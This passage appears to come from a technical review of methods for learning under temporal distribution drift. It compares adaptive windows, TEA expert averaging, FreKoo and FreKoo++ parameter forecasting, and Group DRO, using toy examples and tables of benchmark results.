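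To train a classifier, Baby and colleagues apply the same procedure to each candidate model's past losses and choose the model with the lowest estimated current loss. The chosen model's excess loss on the latest distribution has a similar bound, with $\sqrt{d/r}$ in place of $\sigma/\sqrt r$ and additional terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, where $d$ is the complexity of the model class.

This guarantee does not extend beyond the latest period. If no model's loss changes by more than $\Delta$ between that period and the next, the excess loss can rise by at most $2\Delta$. Past data alone cannot bound $\Delta$.

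The benefit depends on the type of drift. When the noise level was unknown and the true mean oscillated smoothly, the Haar method's squared error was between 0.05 and 0.09, compared with about 0.4 for the adaptive window of Han and colleagues. When the mean jumped at random between 0 and 1, the adaptive window did better, with an error of about 0.21 against 0.24 to 0.29 for the Haar method. On the Dubai apartment sales, the Haar method chose better models when only 1% of the data was available for validation, with an error of 0.072 against 0.079. With 5% for validation, the adaptive window did slightly better, with an error of 0.072 against 0.074.

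### Forecasting the next model

Weighting past periods lags behind a steady trend, as TDRO's target does. Temporal domain generalisation methods use the order of past periods to prepare a model for future ones. Many learn how the best parameters have changed from period to period and extrapolate that change.

The one-parameter model shows what this can gain and lose. Suppose the past means are again 0, 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through them predicts 4. The excess losses are:

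| Method | Forecast | Trend continues (4) | Trend stalls (3) | Return to the start (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Last period only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| ERM or Group DRO | 1.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If the trend can only continue or return to the start, the straight line has a lower expected loss than Group DRO when the probability of continuing is above about 0.69.

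Extrapolation also magnifies noise. In the earlier example without drift, with ten periods of ten observations, extending a fitted line by one period gives an expected excess loss of 0.047, compared with 0.010 for the average of all the data and 0.019 for Group DRO's midpoint. A single abnormal period can cause a much larger error. If the period means are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the fitted line predicts 4 for the next period. If the mean instead returns to 0, the excess loss is 16, compared with 4 for Group DRO.

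### Averaging a model from each period

Forecasting every parameter of a large network is expensive. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem to forecasting a few numbers in a method called Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA):

1. Train a base network on all past periods by ERM.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the latest to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes. This gives one "expert" network per period.
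3. Find the few directions in which the experts differ most, and forecast where the next period will lie along them.
4. Average the experts' parameters, giving more weight to those closer to the forecast.

The experts must stay similar, because the average of two very different networks may work badly. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so TEA can move its average towards the forecast but not beyond the range of its experts. For past means of 0 to 3 and a forecast of 4, its default type of weighting could give the experts weights of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The prediction is then 2.33, with an excess loss of 2.78 if the trend continues and 5.44 if the mean returns to 0.

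The table shows average accuracy on future periods for four of the Wild-Time datasets. DiWA also averages networks, but takes no account of dates.

| Task | ERM | DiWA | Latest expert alone | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Satellite images | 59.8% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| News headlines | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 72.1% |
| Paper titles | 52.4% | 52.8% | 54.6% | 55.2% |

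TEA was also more accurate than ERM in the worst future period on all four, by 1.0 to 8.0 points. Training TEA took about a third longer on average than training ERM.

Forecasting accounts for only part of the gain. On the portraits and paper titles, most of the gain came from fine-tuning the base network on the latest period, and on the portraits DiWA did equally well without any dates. The complete method helped most on satellite images, where it was 2.0 points ahead of the latest expert.

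Liu and colleagues did not test Group DRO. TEA beat its own ERM baseline on all four datasets, by 0.6 to 7.5 points. In Yao and colleagues' Wild-Time comparison, GroupDRO-T trailed ERM on all four, by 0.9 to 10.2 points. The two studies used different splits and training, so the sizes of these gaps are not comparable.

### Trends and cycles in the parameters

A straight-line forecast fails when the drift is seasonal. To handle such drift, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, treat the parameters' path over time as a sum of waves. Their method, FreKoo, uses the Fourier transform to split the path into its strongest waves, which are usually the slow ones, and a remainder that they regard as mostly noise. It encodes the strongest waves so that multiplying by a single learned matrix, which approximates a Koopman operator, moves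 them forward by one period. It does not extrapolate the remainder, but penalises abrupt changes in it.

FreKoo requires evenly spaced periods and a preset share of waves to keep. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. It describes the parameters' path over time as a sum of components that each oscillate, grow or decay at a learned rate, so it can predict parameters for any future date. It extends the lasting components and holds the short-lived ones at their latest values.

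The table compares both methods with ERM and with training on the last period alone. The first three rows are error rates and the last two are average absolute errors.

| Task | ERM | Last period | FreKoo | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 18.6% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Popularity of news articles | 33.8% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Electricity demand | 23.0% | 25.8% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
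| House prices | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Energy use of appliances | 10.2 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The gains are large where the drift is regular, as with the digits and electricity demand. The digits rotate by another 15 degrees each period, and electricity demand is seasonal. The gains are small for news articles, which drifted only slightly. The forecast itself matters on the electricity data, since removing the Koopman step raised FreKoo's error to 28.9%, above that of ERM. However, each test uses a single future period, which for electricity demand is one fortnight after 29 fortnights of training.

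Neither study includes Group DRO. The most similar method in the newer study is V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between past periods. On six datasets with irregular dates, V-REx did better than ERM on three and worse on three, while FreKoo++ did better than both on all six. On the Yearbook portraits, the error rates were 5.4% for FreKoo++, 8.6% for ERM and 8.9% for V-REx.

### When the drift changes course

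A defender of worst-case training can reply that all these methods depend on the drift continuing in a form they can model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TEA "cannot guarantee performance with abrupt shifts". Yu and colleagues prove a bound on FreKoo's excess loss, but it depends on the error of the parameter forecast, which could be any size after a break. The bound for FreKoo++ also grows with how far ahead it forecasts, linearly if no component grows over time and exponentially otherwise. RIDER's error formula holds only while the correlations between periods stay the same. The adaptive method of Baby and colleagues handles breaks that have already happened, but not one after the last observation.

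Group DRO's guarantee still holds when conditions suddenly return to those of a past period, which is when forecasting the trend can do the most harm, but it does not cover a sudden change to new conditions.

Most of the experiments do not test this reply. The Wild-Time datasets change gradually by design. The stock-market data include the crisis of 2008, but the results combine the years 2006 to 2012, so they do not show how RIDER performed when the crisis began. The taxi data contain a real disruption, but RIDER had access to the November records, which showed that the disruption had largely passed.

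Yu and colleagues tested reversals with artificial data that rotated back and forth over 37 periods. FreKoo predicted the last period better than three other forecasting methods. The training data already contained the same reversals, so this tests whether a method can learn a cycle rather than whether it can handle a change it has not seen before.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing a break in the trend by shuffling the past periods, so that TEA learned from a sequence with no meaningful trend. TEA's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.5% on the portraits and from 62.5% to 60.9% on satellite images, but stayed above ERM's. Because the future periods were unchanged, the experiment shows that TEA tolerates a disordered history, but not whether it tolerates a break after training.

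They also reversed the weights, so that the experts farthest from the forecast counted most. This is a rough stand-in for a forecast that points the wrong way:

| Task | ERM | TEA | TEA with reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.5% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| Rotated digits | 92.1% | 94.5% | 77.0% |
| Paper titles | 52.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |

If these were the only two outcomes, TEA would have higher expected accuracy than ERM when the chance of a correct forecast was above 42% on the portraits, 44% on the paper titles and 87% on the digits. A wrong forecast can therefore lower accuracy far more than a correct one raises it. The test did not include a Group DRO model, so it is unknown whether worst-case training would have avoided that loss.
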